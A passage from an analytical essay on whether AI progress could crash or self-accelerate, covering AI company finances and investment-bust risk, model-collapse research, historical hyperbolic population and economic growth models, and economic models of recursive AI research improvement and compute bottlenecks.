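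The compute that runs those models is easier to lose, especially if it is rented. InterCapital's *Meet the father of Claude* describes a contract under which Anthropic pays SpaceX $1.25 billion a month for access to two of its computing clusters. The contract runs until May 2029, but either company can end it with 90 days' notice. If Anthropic lost such a contract, it would keep its models but have fewer chips for serving customers, running experiments and training a successor.

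Knowledge of how to build AI is thus hard to lose, but the capability people can afford to run could crash. The risk to unpublished methods is somewhere in between, because few people know them. If a company failed, though, its creditors would have strong reason to sell its models, and its researchers would take much of their knowledge to new employers.

A shortage of money could weaken the loop well before it affected users. Serving customers brings in revenue immediately, while an experiment may pay off a year later or never, so a company short of money would probably cut research compute first. Its existing models would remain as good as before, but the next ones would arrive later.

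### The arguments for and against an investment bust

AI companies have promised to spend far more than they currently earn. *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026) reported the figures Anthropic published in November 2026, shortly before it sold shares to the public.

| Anthropic | Second quarter of 2026 | Third quarter of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $11.6 billion | $17 billion |
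| Revenue growth on the previous quarter | 144% | 47% |
| Operating expenses | $10.6 billion | $17.5 billion |
| Operating profit or loss | $974 million profit | $567 million loss |

The company blamed the loss mainly on expensive compute bought under short-term contracts. Its net loss was far larger, $23.3 billion, but most of that was an accounting charge on notes that investors can convert into shares. Its spending commitments are more worrying. They total $895.4 billion, about 13 years of revenue at the third-quarter rate, and are mostly for compute and infrastructure.

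赵 (2026), in *Anthropic业绩“好但不够好”*, cites a Reuters report that an earlier draft of Anthropic's filing listed at least $518 billion of spending commitments over ten years, about 80% of which could not be cancelled. Most of Anthropic's bill might therefore stay the same if its customers left. These commitments make a crash more likely than a city's upkeep does, because upkeep falls when people leave.

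Revenue growth has slowed as well. Blodget (2026), in *Anthropic’s growth just flattened (really)*, estimated that Anthropic's revenue barely grew between July and September. One calculation that 赵 reports puts growth at 3.4% to 6.6% a month in August and September, down from about 33% a month earlier in the year. Even the slower pace would amount to between 49% and 115% a year. So far only the growth rate has fallen, and revenue is still rising. The danger is that the spending plans assumed much faster growth.

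Falling prices add to the problem. Price cuts and discounts reduced Anthropic's revenue by about $600 million between the two quarters, according to Nolan. With competition from cheaper models, AI use could soar while revenue disappoints. That would hurt lenders and shareholders, but it wouldn't be a decline in AI.

The weakest point may be the companies that borrow to buy chips and rent them out. In October 2026 the interest rate on the long-term debt of CoreWeave, the largest of them, passed 16%, twice the junk-bond rate given in *Is CoreWeave’s Very Bad Week the Beginning of the End* (Baker, 2026). Baker doubts that CoreWeave's business can survive at such rates. The research firm Gartner estimates that owners of AI data centres need $8.5 trillion in revenue by the end of 2030 to cover their investment and financing costs and earn a 12% return, as reported in *'How many canaries have we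 killed in the coal mine?'* (Ma, 2026).

Trouble at one company could also spread because some AI companies fund one another. The chipmaker Nvidia, for instance, owns part of CoreWeave. If lenders demanded higher interest, companies like CoreWeave would order fewer chips, their suppliers would earn less, and investors would become even more nervous. The financial loop that pays for AI growth would then reduce funding.

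But people have predicted this bust many times. Ma lists a series of alarms since 2022, and after each one profits kept growing and share prices recovered. Dan Greenhaus, a strategist he quotes, considers CoreWeave one of the riskiest parts of the boom and not representative of the rest. Chip suppliers' earnings still pointed to strong demand, and CoreWeave's chief executive said its backlog of orders was more than enough to cover its debts. But even Greenhaus doubts that every company could go on raising money if interest rates kept rising.

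Investors still seemed confident a month later. Anthropic raised a record $81.3 billion when it listed its shares in November, as CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026) reported. The price was above the expected range and valued the company at $1.5 trillion, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic prices its IPO at $83 per share* (2026). The company already had $146.6 billion in cash, short-term investments and available credit at the end of September, so it is unlikely to run out of money soon. The sale is weaker evidence about later years, because investors are usually most willing to invest near the top of a boom. The valuation was about 22 times annualized third-quarter revenue, which makes sense only if revenue keeps growing fast.

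A bust is a serious possibility because the boom meets the conditions for overshoot: growth is very fast, customers will pay only so much, and companies order data centres years before they know how much that is. It is less clear that overbuilding would lower that limit. Investors who had lost money might avoid even sound AI companies for years, but a glut of chips would also make compute cheaper, which would attract new users. The herd whose numbers rose and fell is therefore a better comparison than the one that died out.

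### What a bust would leave behind

A deep fall in investment does not necessarily reduce the amount of working compute. Suppose every chip lasts exactly five years and companies have been doubling their purchases every year. Purchases then drop by half and stay there. The stock of working chips still grows 55% over the next three years, because the chips that wear out were bought when purchases were much smaller. It then falls, settling 29% above its level when the bust began. If purchases stopped altogether, 90% of the chips would still work after two years, about half after four, and none after five.

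If the chips' owners went bankrupt, most of the chips would probably stay in use unless demand for AI itself collapsed. A buyer who got them cheaply would only have to cover the cost of electricity, staff and repairs, not their original price. Similarly, the telecommunications bust of the early 2000s ruined many investors but left behind fibre-optic cables that later internet companies used. Chips age much faster than cables, so a long bust would waste more of the investment. The buildings and power connections would keep their value for longer than the chips.

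AI research has also been through busts, now known as AI winters, when funding shrank in the 1970s and again in the late 1980s. Many projects ended, but the main ideas remained in use. Backpropagation, the method of training neural networks that became popular in 1986, before the second winter, is still the basis of training today. A new winter could delay the AI development loop by several years, but it would be unlikely to take AI back to an earlier level.

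### Could models get worse by training on their own output?

An investment bust would reduce what people can spend on AI. Researchers have also studied how the models themselves could get worse. As AI-generated text spreads across the internet, developers may train new models partly on the output of older ones, including the errors.

Suppose each generation of a model is a bell curve fitted to 100 random numbers drawn from the previous generation's curve. The standard fit underestimates the variance, a measure of the curve's spread, by 1% on average. After 100 generations, the average variance has fallen to 37% of the original. Rare values disappear first, because a sample of 100 often contains none of them, and later generations can't learn what is missing from their data.

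In *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (2024), Shumailov and colleagues called this process model collapse and demonstrated it in a small language model. They trained the model on Wikipedia articles, had it generate a new dataset of the same size, trained the next generation on that dataset, and repeated these steps. Each generation tended to be worse at predicting real text than the last. By the ninth, a prompt about medieval architecture produced a list of jackrabbits with tails of different colours. When the researchers kept a random 10% of the original data in every generation, the damage was minor.

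This design is a worst case, since few developers would throw away most or all of their real data. In *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (2024), Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues tested a more realistic one, in which each generation trains on the original data plus everything that earlier generations have produced. In a simple statistical model, the error grows in proportion to the number of generations if new data replace the old. If the data accumulate, the second generation adds at most 1/4 of the first generation's error, the third at most 1/9, the fourth at most 1/16 and so on, so the total never exceeds 1.65 times the first generation's error. In their experiments with models of text, images and molecules, replacing the data also made the models worse, and accumulating it prevented the collapse.

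A bounded error can still be a problem. Dohmatob and colleagues showed in 2024 that even a tiny share of synthetic data can stop a larger training set from improving a model (recounted in Zhang, Yuan and Zhang, 2026, *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models*). This is compatible with the result on accumulated data, because a model may plateau at some level of error without getting worse in each generation.

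In *Model Collapse Does Not Mean What You Think* (2025), Schaeffer and colleagues found eight definitions of model collapse in the research, some of which conflict, and concluded that several of the most alarming scenarios depend on unrealistic conditions and are easy to avoid. A company that notices its new model is worse can also keep using the old one, whose weights it still has. Capability would fall only if the company missed the damage in testing or the old model became less useful as the world changed.

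Zhang and colleagues consider self-generated data only one of the obstacles to self-improvement. Models that revise their own answers without outside feedback often stop improving after a few rounds, and sometimes make their answers worse. Systems that rewrite their own code still depend on tests that people designed. These limits suggest that a loop cut off from the world would soon plateau. But AI development also draws on experiments, users and automatic checks of code or proofs, which supply information that the model did not produce and can filter out bad output before it becomes training data.

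A slower danger is that people may supply less original data. Zhang and colleagues cite work by Acemoglu and co-authors (2026), who warn of a "knowledge collapse" in which AI gives good personalised advice while general human knowledge gradually declines. If people who rely on AI learn and write less, its use will erode a resource it depends on, and the effect might take years to notice. Overgrazed lichen is a fair comparison, except that existing writing doesn't disappear when a model trains on it. New knowledge could still run short in fields where only people can provide it.

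## What the long history of population and economic growth shows

The history of the world's population is a longer test of the collapse argument than that of any reindeer herd or company. For about two thousand years, the population's growth rate tended to rise as the population grew. In 1960, three researchers at the University of Illinois calculated when that trend would become impossible.

### The doomsday equation

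Biologists usually assume that crowding slows a population's growth because animals compete for food. In *Doomsday*, von Foerster, Mora and Amiot (1960) suggested that humans might be an exception. People can communicate and cooperate, so a larger population may be better at overcoming natural hazards and improving its living conditions. If so, the growth rate should rise with population, which makes the growth exponent p larger than 1.

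To test the idea, they gathered 24 estimates of world population between the time of Christ and 1958 and found the hyperbolic curve that fitted them best:

N = 179 billion / (2026.87 − t)^0.99

N is the population and t is the year. The estimates typically differed from the curve by about 7%. The power of 0.99 corresponds to p = 2.01, so the population behaved almost exactly like a quantity with p = 2, for which each doubling takes half of the time left before the singularity. In 1960 the next doubling would have taken about 34 years. (The paper prints the fraction as 0.445, but its own equations give 0.50.)

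N becomes infinite when t reaches 2026.87, which is Friday, 13 November 2026. The exact day, von Foerster's birthday, was a joke, as the mathematical biologist Joel Cohen explained in *Scientists predicted doomsday for November 13, 2026* (Gibbs, 2026). The date had a margin of error of five and a half years either way. But von Foerster and his colleagues took the trend seriously. They calculated that Charlemagne could have predicted the date to within 300 years from the evidence of his time, Elizabeth I to within 110 and Napoleon to within 30.

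The formula predicted world population well for three decades. In the 1970s and 1980s it was more accurate than most demographers' projections, according to bdnews24's *1960 Science paper predicted human population doomsday on Nov 13, 2026* (2026). The table compares its predictions with United Nations estimates.

| Year | Formula (billions) | Actual population (billions) |
|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 2.8 | 3.0 |
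| 1970 | 3.3 | 3.7 |
| 1980 | 4.0 | 4.4 |
| 1990 | 5.0 | 5.3 |
| 2000 | 6.9 | 6.2 |
| 2010 | 10.9 | 7.0 |
| 2020 | 26.6 | 7.9 |

The population was still above the formula's prediction in 1994, halfway to the predicted date, as Willms noted in *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026; Is it Really Coming?* But its growth had fallen below the predicted rate well before then. In the 1980s the population grew by a fifth, while the formula required just over a quarter. It stayed close to the curve only because very fast growth in the 1960s had put it ahead. Someone who compared only population levels would have noticed the change about a decade late, which is a good reason to watch growth rates when looking for the end of an acceleration.

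On November 13, 2026, the world had about 8.3 billion people, according to the United Nations figure cited in *In 1960, scientists predicted the world would end on November 13, 2026* (DeGeurin, 2026).

Whether this was a failed prediction depends on what the authors meant. In *Science* in 2026, the economist Javier Birchenall reviewed the paper's innovations, early successes and ultimate failure. Rocha (2026), in *Prediction misses the point of von Foerster's "doomsday" equation*, replied that Birchenall had missed its irony. Rocha, who had discussed the paper with von Foerster, says von Foerster never believed in a doomsday in 2026. Rocha thinks the paper's point was that complex systems regulate themselves, so past trends can't predict their future.

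The paper by von Foerster and his colleagues supports part of this reading. It says that the population will approach infinity only if it keeps growing as before, and it calls for a "peoplo-stat", a control mechanism that would hold the population steady by roughly halving the birth rate. But it describes such a mechanism as extraordinarily difficult to establish and doesn't predict that one will emerge.

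### Why population growth sped up and then slowed

In 1993 the economist Michael Kremer offered an explanation for the acceleration. Every person has some chance of thinking of something useful, and once an idea exists everyone can use it, so technology improves faster when there are more people. Better technology produces more food, and while most people live near subsistence, more food leads to more people rather than higher incomes.

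Suppose that the growth rate of technology is proportional to the population, and that the population is proportional to the level of technology. The population's growth rate is then proportional to its size, so dN/dt is proportional to N² and p = 2, almost exactly the value in the 1960 formula.

Kremer also compared regions that rising seas had separated at the end of the last ice age. By about 1500, Eurasia and Africa, which together formed the largest region, had the most advanced technology and the densest population. The Americas came next, then Australia, then Tasmania, as his theory predicts. The evidence is only suggestive, though, because these regions also differed in climate and in the plants and animals people could domesticate.

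Kremer's loop works only if extra output leads to extra people, and in the twentieth century that link broke. Medicine, sanitation and better food supplies lowered death rates while birth rates stayed high, so the population grew faster than ever. Then birth rates fell too. Demographers call this sequence the demographic transition. Population growth peaked at 2.1% a year in 1968 and has since fallen by half, according to the charitable funder Open Philanthropy. The average woman had about 5.3 children in 1963 and has about 2.2 now (James 2026, *In 1963, the average woman on Earth had about 5.3 children*). That is close to the "just a little above two children" that von Foerster and his colleagues had called for. Cohen told Gibbs that they hadn't considered that people might choose this for themselves.

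This history is the clearest counterexample to the claim that accelerating growth must crash unless a reset renews it. The feedback was more than proportional and the planet was finite, yet there has been no crash or reset. Growth slowed mostly because of changes within the feedback loop, such as rising prosperity and falling child mortality, rather than food shortages. The slowdown has been gradual so far. The world still gains about 75 million people a year, roughly as many as in 1968, though its population is now more than twice as large.

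The United Nations expects the population to peak at 10.3 billion in the 2080s, according to Kurier's *Weltbevölkerung* (2026). If families stay small, the population will then shrink slowly because of low birth rates, unlike a herd that starves after destroying its food supply.

### How AI could restore the loop

The industrial economy kept growing as birth rates fell, partly because machines took over physical work. But until recently machines could do little research. A richer society could educate more of its people and pay more of them to be scientists, but its wealth no longer reliably produced a larger population. Alexander (2019) argues in *1960* that this cancelled the singularity, and that AI might bring it back by making it possible to turn money into researchers again.

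Open Philanthropy illustrates the feedback with a toy economy. It starts with one unit each of labour, capital, skills and technology, which together produce one unit of output a year. Over a generation, reinvestment doubles every input. Doubling labour, capital and skills doubles output, and doubling technology doubles it again, so output rises to 4. The economy now has four times as much to reinvest, which raises each input from 2 to 6 and output to 6 × 6 = 36. Output grows fourfold in the first generation and ninefold in the second. If technology had stayed at 1, output would have only doubled each generation.

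In this example, labour responds to output, as it did when more food meant more people. Economists often assume instead that labour and technology grow at fixed rates that don't depend on output. If these inputs are important enough, they limit the whole economy to steady growth, however much it invests in everything else. Falling birth rates moved the real economy closer to this assumption. AI that could replace human workers, especially researchers, would make labour grow with output again. More output would pay for more chips, which would run more AI researchers, whose ideas would raise output further.

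For AI to make growth self-accelerating, it has to replace people in nearly all the work that matters. An essential step that still needs human judgement, a physical experiment or a regulator's approval could limit growth even if AI labour were almost free. The new ideas must also be valuable enough to offset the growing difficulty of finding them. We can't tell from history whether these conditions will be met, because no past period of growth had artificial researchers.

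During the demographic transition, people stopped a powerful feedback loop by having fewer children as they became richer. If AI restored the loop, there is little reason to expect a similar change in behaviour to stop it again, because companies with more money tend to buy more chips. A slowdown could still come from weak demand, a shortage of some input, or a decision by governments to limit AI development.

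### Economic history as a series of growth modes

Kremer's model treats history as a single accelerating process. The economist Robin Hanson proposed in 2000 that it was a series of separate periods, or modes, each with roughly exponential growth. He fitted three of them to estimates of world output over the past two million years:

| Growth mode | Doubling time of output |
|---|---|
| Hunting | 224,000 years |
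| Farming | 909 years |
| Industry | 6.3 years |

The last figure is the rate that Hanson's curve approaches, and the world economy has not reached it. Output took 19 years to double between 2000 and 2019.

Output doubled about 250 times as fast under farming as under hunting, and about 140 times as fast under industry as under farming. If another mode of growth brought a similar jump, the economy would double every 9 to 16 days. Hanson considered this only a weak suggestion. It rests on two past transitions, which don't show what a third would involve or when it would happen.

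In the growth rule, p stays near 1 within each mode while k jumps from one mode to the next. Each jump is a qualitative change, but it doesn't have to follow a crisis. A faster mode can begin as a tiny part of the economy and outgrow the rest. Suppose farming started with a thousandth of the output of hunting. At Hanson's rates, it would need ten doublings to catch up, or about 9,000 years, during which hunting output would grow by 3%. In the theory of urban growth cycles, by contrast, innovation has to arrive in time to prevent a collapse.

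The data for the early modes are extremely rough. Nobody measured output in prehistory, so economists estimate it by multiplying a guess at the population by a subsistence income. Open Philanthropy, for example, multiplies 4 million people by $400 a year to get a world output of $1.6 billion in 10,000 BCE, in 1990 prices. Changes in estimated output before about 1800 therefore mostly reflect changes in estimated population.

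### Accelerating growth with random shocks

In 2020 David Roodman, an economist then working for Open Philanthropy, tested whether a single accelerating process could explain the past 12,000 years of economic growth. His model allows the growth rate to rise with output and adds random shocks for events such as plagues, wars and lucky inventions. Each shock changes output and so affects all later growth.

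Chance greatly affects when output becomes infinite in Roodman's fitted model. When he started the model in 10,000 BCE and ran it 20 times, output became infinite before 3000 BCE in one run, while in others it hadn't done so by 5000 CE. Across 10,000 runs, the actual history mostly stayed between the 40th and 60th percentiles, which is a good fit. Starting from the real economy of 2019, he estimated that the median date for output becoming infinite is 2047, with a 95% confidence range for that median of 16 years either way.

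Roodman then checked whether the model could have predicted each data point from the ones before it. If the model were right, the actual values should have been spread evenly across the percentiles of its predictions. Output in 1820 was at the 95th percentile, and output in 1870 and 1913 was also above the 90th. Four values since 1990 were unusually low. The industrial revolution therefore seems to have been a break from the earlier trend, as Hanson's account implies, and recent growth has been slower and steadier than the model predicts. That slowdown may be permanent or, as Roodman says, a pause of a century or so.

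The date of 2047 thus deserves little confidence. The 16-year range shows only how precisely the fitted model estimates the median date. Random shocks could put the actual date well before or after the median, and the range doesn't allow for the possibility that the rule of growth has changed. The 1960 formula had an even narrower margin and failed because the rule changed.

Roodman also built a version without the random shocks, in which production depletes natural resources and sunlight slowly replenishes them. Resources accumulate at first, which makes the economic explosion happen a thousand years earlier. Once output takes off, it consumes resources much faster than they recover, and both resources and the economy collapse.

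This is one of the few models that can produce both the long acceleration of history and a crash. But its crash comes from the same kind of assumption as the one in *The Limits to Growth*, that the economy depends on something it destroys. Environmental damage per unit of output is fixed, so nobody in the model can switch to cleaner energy or protect a scarce resource. Roodman hopes the scenario is unrealistic and treats it as evidence of instability, not as a forecast. He also thinks AI is the most plausible cause if long-run growth explodes again.

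### Evolutionary milestones and their shrinking intervals

Several writers have extended the acceleration back to the origin of life. They argue that evolution and human history advance through crises and phase transitions, each bringing a more complex form of organisation and arriving sooner than the last. *Modelling singularities in macroevolution* (Bellina, De Marzo and Loreto, 2025) examines two lists behind this claim. The futurist Ray Kurzweil's list, which builds on work by Theodore Modis, has 27 milestones, from the formation of the Milky Way to the internet. The physicist Alexander Panov's list has 20 milestones, from the origin of life to the collapse of the communist bloc.

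On Panov's list, the wait from each milestone to the next is about 53% of the time then left until 2027. Kurzweil's list follows a similar pattern ending in 2029. Kurzweil expects a technological transformation at that point, while Akop Nazaretyan expects a profound change in civilisation. Panov has speculated about what civilisations might be like after a singularity. Andrey Korotayev instead interprets the same curves as a sign that growth must slow down.

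Some of Panov's transitions involve a crisis that life brought on itself. Cyanobacteria added oxygen to the atmosphere, which killed many organisms that couldn't tolerate it and favoured those that could use it. But in his list, Kurzweil attributes the extinction of the dinosaurs to an asteroid, which had nothing to do with how fast life was evolving. The lists also include agriculture, writing and the printing press without showing that a crisis made them necessary.

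The dates are also very unstable. When Bellina and colleagues refitted the lists, Panov's singularity moved from 2027 to 2016, with an error of about 3 years, and Kurzweil's from 2029 to 2058, with an error of about 18. Using population data from the years 1000 to 2020, they put the population singularity in 2084, 58 years later than the 1960 paper did. Their stated error is only 0.6 years, but the fitted curve implies that the world should gain about 120 million people a year, while the actual gain is about 75 million.

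Their explanation of the acceleration is that new things come from combining existing ones. Every milestone makes more combinations possible, so the next arrives sooner. In the fitted model, each new milestone multiplies the rate by 1.67 for Kurzweil's list and 1.84 for Panov's. Population growth needs a different version of this explanation, based on pairs of people, which gives p = 2. So two curves that both end in a singularity may have different causes. The number of US patents, a more direct measure of invention, has grown only exponentially, with no singularity.

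None of these models includes a limiting factor, such as a resource that can run out or a change in behaviour that can slow growth. Bellina and colleagues therefore conclude that the date of a singularity is "practically unrelated to any constraints or deceleration". If the milestones arrive one at a time, as they do in reality, the model has no singularity and predicts milestones in about 2045 and 2065, before and after the supposed end in 2058. This is a serious problem for anyone who uses the curves to predict a crisis, because the crisis has to come from something the models leave out.

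A more basic problem is that the milestones are chosen by people, who know more about recent history and tend to divide it more finely. Kurzweil's list has a single entry for complex cells, sex, photosynthesis and plate tectonics, but separate entries for modern physics, nuclear energy and the internet. The two lists also differ on major events. Panov puts the discovery of fire at least 600,000 years ago, while Kurzweil's list dates its domestication to 325,000 years ago.

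This habit could produce the whole pattern. Kurzweil's list has four milestones between 10 billion and 1 billion years ago. The next seven tenfold stretches of time, which end a century ago, have three, three, two, four, three, three and three. Anyone who picked about three events from each stretch would get a hyperbolic curve with a singularity close to the date of writing, whatever had happened in history. The similarity between the lists is weak evidence against this explanation, because the people who compiled them may share the same sense of what matters.

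Panov's list ends with the collapse of the communist bloc in about 1990, so his formula can be tested on the years since. It implies further milestones in about 2010, 2019, 2023 and 2025, and then several more in 2026 alone. Someone who knows the formula and looks for events near the first few dates can easily find candidates, such as the breakthrough of deep learning in 2012 and the release of ChatGPT in late 2022, but they could probably have found candidates in any decade of the past century.

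## When AI research speeds itself up: returns and the compute constraint

Economists judge whether AI research will speed itself up by modelling how discoveries are made. In their usual model, better AI supplies more research labour, but each improvement is harder to find than the last.

### The condition for acceleration

Forethought derives the condition from an equation that the economist Charles Jones introduced in 1995:

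dA/dt = δ × L^λ × A^(1−β)

A is software efficiency, L is research labour, and δ sets the overall pace. The exponent λ is at most 1 and reflects how much effort researchers waste by duplicating one another's work. At λ = 0.6, twice as many researchers produce only 52% more. The exponent β is above 0 and reflects how quickly ideas get harder to find. At β = 0.5, if the number of researchers is fixed, the growth rate of efficiency falls by 29% every time efficiency doubles. Human researchers can therefore keep efficiency growing at a steady rate only if their number keeps growing.

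Now suppose that AI does all the research. Software that is twice as efficient can run twice as many AI researchers on the same chips, so the amount of labour is the available compute, C, multiplied by A. Substituting L = C × A gives:

dA/dt = δ × C^λ × A^(1+λ−β)

With C fixed, this is the growth rule with p = 1 + λ − β. Growth accelerates if λ is larger than β, that is, if r = λ/β is above 1. Todd explains this condition in *How AI-driven feedback loops could make things very crazy, very fast* by asking whether doubling research effort, with the same number of chips, at least doubles the quality of the algorithms. If it does, each doubling of the AI workforce is enough to produce another.

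Forethought writes r for the growth exponent p, and this β is unrelated to the β that links a city's output to its population.

Suppose λ = 0.6 and β = 0.5, so that r = 1.2 and p = 1.1. When efficiency doubles, the extra labour raises research output by 52%, but ideas also become harder to find, so the growth rate rises by only 7%. Each doubling takes about 7% less time than the one before. The first ten doublings make the software about a thousand times more efficient and take about 7.5 times as long as the first doubling alone. A becomes infinite after about 15 times the duration of the first doubling.

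If λ is 0.4 instead, r is 0.8 and p is 0.9. Each doubling takes 7% longer than the last, ten of them take about 14 times as long as the first, and A never becomes infinite. The two cases are very different in the long run, but the first thousandfold improvement takes only about twice as long in this case as in the other. If r is close to 1, knowing whether it is above or below 1 is therefore of little help in predicting the next few years.

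In the model, AI researchers grow in number but not in intelligence. Forethought considers it something of a lower bound because AI could also work on becoming more intelligent. But the model may also be too optimistic, because it treats numbers as a substitute for ability. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, points out that the model implies enough first-year computer science students could do better research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models.

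### Estimates of the returns to research

The simplest way to estimate r is to divide the growth rate of software efficiency by the growth rate of research effort. Tadepalli estimates that the compute needed to run AI at a given level of performance falls by a factor of 2.5 a year, while the staff of leading AI companies grows by a factor of about 2.4. As continuous growth rates these are 0.92 and 0.86, which gives an r of 1.07.

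Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024), in *Estimating Idea Production*, applied more careful statistical methods to several kinds of software. Their best data came from the chess program Stockfish. Ho and Whitfill (2025), in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, added language models, and Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025) used an estimate based on computer vision. The table gives the results, some taken from Tadepalli's compilation. The ranges are only roughly comparable because they come from different methods.

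| Software | Central estimate of r | Range | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | 0.83 | 0.53–1.12 | Erdil and colleagues |
| Computer vision | not given | 0.82–2.42 | Erdil and colleagues |
| Reinforcement learning | not given | 0.46–3.67 | Erdil and colleagues |
| Solvers for logic problems | not given | 1.28–6.90 | Erdil and colleagues |
| Linear programming | not given | 0.25–3.10 | Erdil and colleagues |
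| Computer vision | 1.2 | 0.4–3.6 | Forethought |
| Computer vision | 1.26 | 0.73–2.09 | Ho and Whitfill |
| Language models | 1.89 | 1.07–3.21 | Ho and Whitfill |
| Running AI models | 1.07 | 0.45–2.52 | Tadepalli |

An earlier survey by Eth and Davidson (2025), which Tadepalli also lists, puts r between 1 and 4. Together, the estimates make an r above 1 somewhat more likely than not, but all except two of the ranges in the table include values both above and below 1.

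The data behind these estimates are poor. For language models, Ho and Whitfill measured research effort by counting published papers on language processing. This count misses ideas from other fields, such as a way of connecting neural network layers that was developed for computer vision and is now used in Transformers. Academic research has probably grown more slowly than the AI companies, so including more of it would reduce the measured growth in effort and raise r.

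Other errors push the estimates too high. Counting only staff leaves out experimental compute, which has grown faster. Ho and Whitfill estimate that OpenAI's spending on compute grew about 3.7-fold a year while its staff grew 2.3-fold. When both count as research effort, weighted by cost, r comes out slightly below 1. Erdil and colleagues also warn that dividing one growth rate by another probably overstates the returns in chess by a lot, and Tadepalli's estimate uses the same method. Even Erdil and colleagues' own chess result is only weak evidence that effort drives progress, because they could not correct for reverse causation, such as progress attracting more effort.

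All of these estimates also come from periods when research effort grew at most a few-fold a year. Automation could multiply research effort a thousandfold in a short time, and nobody has observed what happens to λ and β when it grows that fast.

### Weak links in partly automated research

The derivation of r assumes that AI does all the research. As long as people have to do some of it, their part can slow down the rest. Economists call such essential but slow tasks weak links, and Jones and Christopher Tonetti argued in 2026 that these tasks limit the growth explosion that AI might otherwise cause.

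If AI can do nine tenths of the work in a research project and every task is indispensable, it can make the project at most ten times faster, even if it becomes infinitely fast and all the human researchers move to the remaining tenth. The limit is higher if good work on some tasks can partly make up for little work on others. With the degree of flexibility that Tadepalli uses as a baseline, the limit would be about 370 times. For research to keep accelerating, AI must therefore take over more of the remaining tasks as well as get cheaper at those it already does.

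Tadepalli turns this into two conditions, both of which must hold:

- Efficiency: AI gets cheaper to run fast enough to outpace the growing difficulty of ideas. This is the usual condition, r above 1.
- Capability: the share of research that only people can do shrinks fast enough. Tadepalli defines a similar ratio for this, which must also be above 1.

Capability alone isn't enough, because it spreads a fixed amount of AI labour over more tasks without adding to it.

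Tadepalli estimates the second ratio from the length of task that AI models can complete with a 50% success rate, as measured by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI. Since 2023 that length has doubled every 131 days, and Tadepalli attributes a little under half of the growth to better software. Judging by how long people take on METR's test tasks, each doubling lets AI take over about 60% of the remaining work. The resulting ratio is 3.45, far above the threshold, while the efficiency ratio of 1.07 is barely above it.

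Both ratios are uncertain. When Tadepalli drew the inputs at random from their plausible ranges 200,000 times, both conditions held in 49% of cases, but he warns against reading this as the probability of a self-sustaining acceleration. The efficiency ratio was the lower of the two in 80% of cases, and knowing how fast efficiency is improving would remove 45% of the uncertainty about the outcome. The model omits experiments that need compute, which would make acceleration harder, and AI that chooses research directions better than any human, which would make it easier.

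The result for capability depends on METR's tasks being typical of AI research. Those tasks are mostly well-defined software and research work, so the true share of work that AI can take over may be growing more slowly.

In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) test whether the loop can sustain itself at today's level of automation. They measure capability on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks. On past trends, doubling training compute adds about 4.5 points, and they assume that doubling software efficiency does the same. They also take r to be about 1. Under these assumptions, the loop sustains itself if a 4.5-point gain doubles research effort, an increase of about 15% per point.

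The observed figure is lower. Even if Claude made Anthropic's engineers four times as productive, as they reported in a survey, research effort would have risen by only about 9% per point since February 2025. A gain of 4.5 points would then raise effort by about half instead of doubling it. Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is probably an overestimate, but they see evidence that each new point is adding more than earlier ones did. The loop could therefore cross the threshold later even if r stays the same.

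It could also cross the threshold for only a short time. Suppose that training a model has two processes that each use half of the compute, and that AI can improve only one of them. Making that process ten times more efficient reduces the total compute needed by 45%, and making it a hundred times more efficient reduces it by 49.5%. Overall efficiency can never more than double. Cunningham and colleagues expect such "growth spurts" because AI helps more with some kinds of research than others, and because some improvements have low limits. For example, if a program already uses half of a chip's potential, nobody can make it more than twice as fast on that chip.

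### Can research labour replace experiments?

Even AI that could do every research task would need compute to test its ideas. In the idea equation, labour is the only input to research, so a fixed stock of compute limits the number of AI researchers but not the number of experiments. A more realistic model includes both labour and compute for experiments as inputs.

The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily one input can replace another. At σ = 0, more labour is useless without more experiments, and vice versa. When σ is above 1, plentiful labour can make up for scarce compute without limit, for instance by designing better experiments or learning more from small ones. The table shows what would happen to research output if labour grew while compute stayed fixed, assuming that the two start out equally important.

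| σ | Output with 1,000 times the labour | Output with unlimited labour |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 2 |
| 0.83 | 10 | 32 |
| 1 | 32 | no limit |
| 2.58 | 330 | no limit |

When σ is below 1, a permanent acceleration is practically impossible with fixed compute. Suppose that σ is 0.83 and that λ and β are 0.6 and 0.5 as before, so that r alone would imply acceleration. An unlimited supply of AI researchers raises research output 32-fold, which, after allowing for duplicated work, raises the growth rate of software efficiency 8-fold. More labour no longer helps after that, and ideas keep getting harder to find. By the time the software is 64 times more efficient, its growth rate has fallen back to its level before AI took over. If efficiency had been tripling every year, this 64-fold improvement would take about 19 months instead of 45. Progress would then continue but keep slowing.

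If σ is exactly 1, growth can still accelerate, but only if the returns r, multiplied by labour's share of research spending, exceed 1. Ho and Whitfill put compute's share at about two thirds, which leaves one third for labour, so r would have to be above 3. Multiplying by one third cuts their estimate for language models from 1.89 to 0.63 and brings all their other estimates below 1 as well.

Davidson's *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?* responds to researchers at Epoch AI who had argued that a software-driven acceleration would last only until compute became the bottleneck. He calculates that if σ is 0.83, even an unlimited supply of superintelligent AI would speed up software progress only about 30-fold. In the discussion of his essay, he accepts a historical argument that σ must be higher. The ratio of labour to compute in AI research has changed by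 several orders of magnitude, and if the two were poor substitutes, one of them should have become a hard limit by now, but neither has.

That argument is persuasive if the relevant input is compute of any kind. It is weaker, as Davidson concedes, if researchers need experiments close in size to the largest models. A modern chip can run a vast number of experiments at the scale of ten years ago, but these may reveal little about today's models. More efficient software doesn't increase the number of experiments researchers can run near the largest scale, because the largest models benefit from it as much as the experiments do.

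Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure σ from the behaviour of AI companies. Compute has become much cheaper relative to researchers. If companies respond by using much more compute per researcher, the two are probably good substitutes. The data consisted of 27 observations, each covering one company in one year, from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024.

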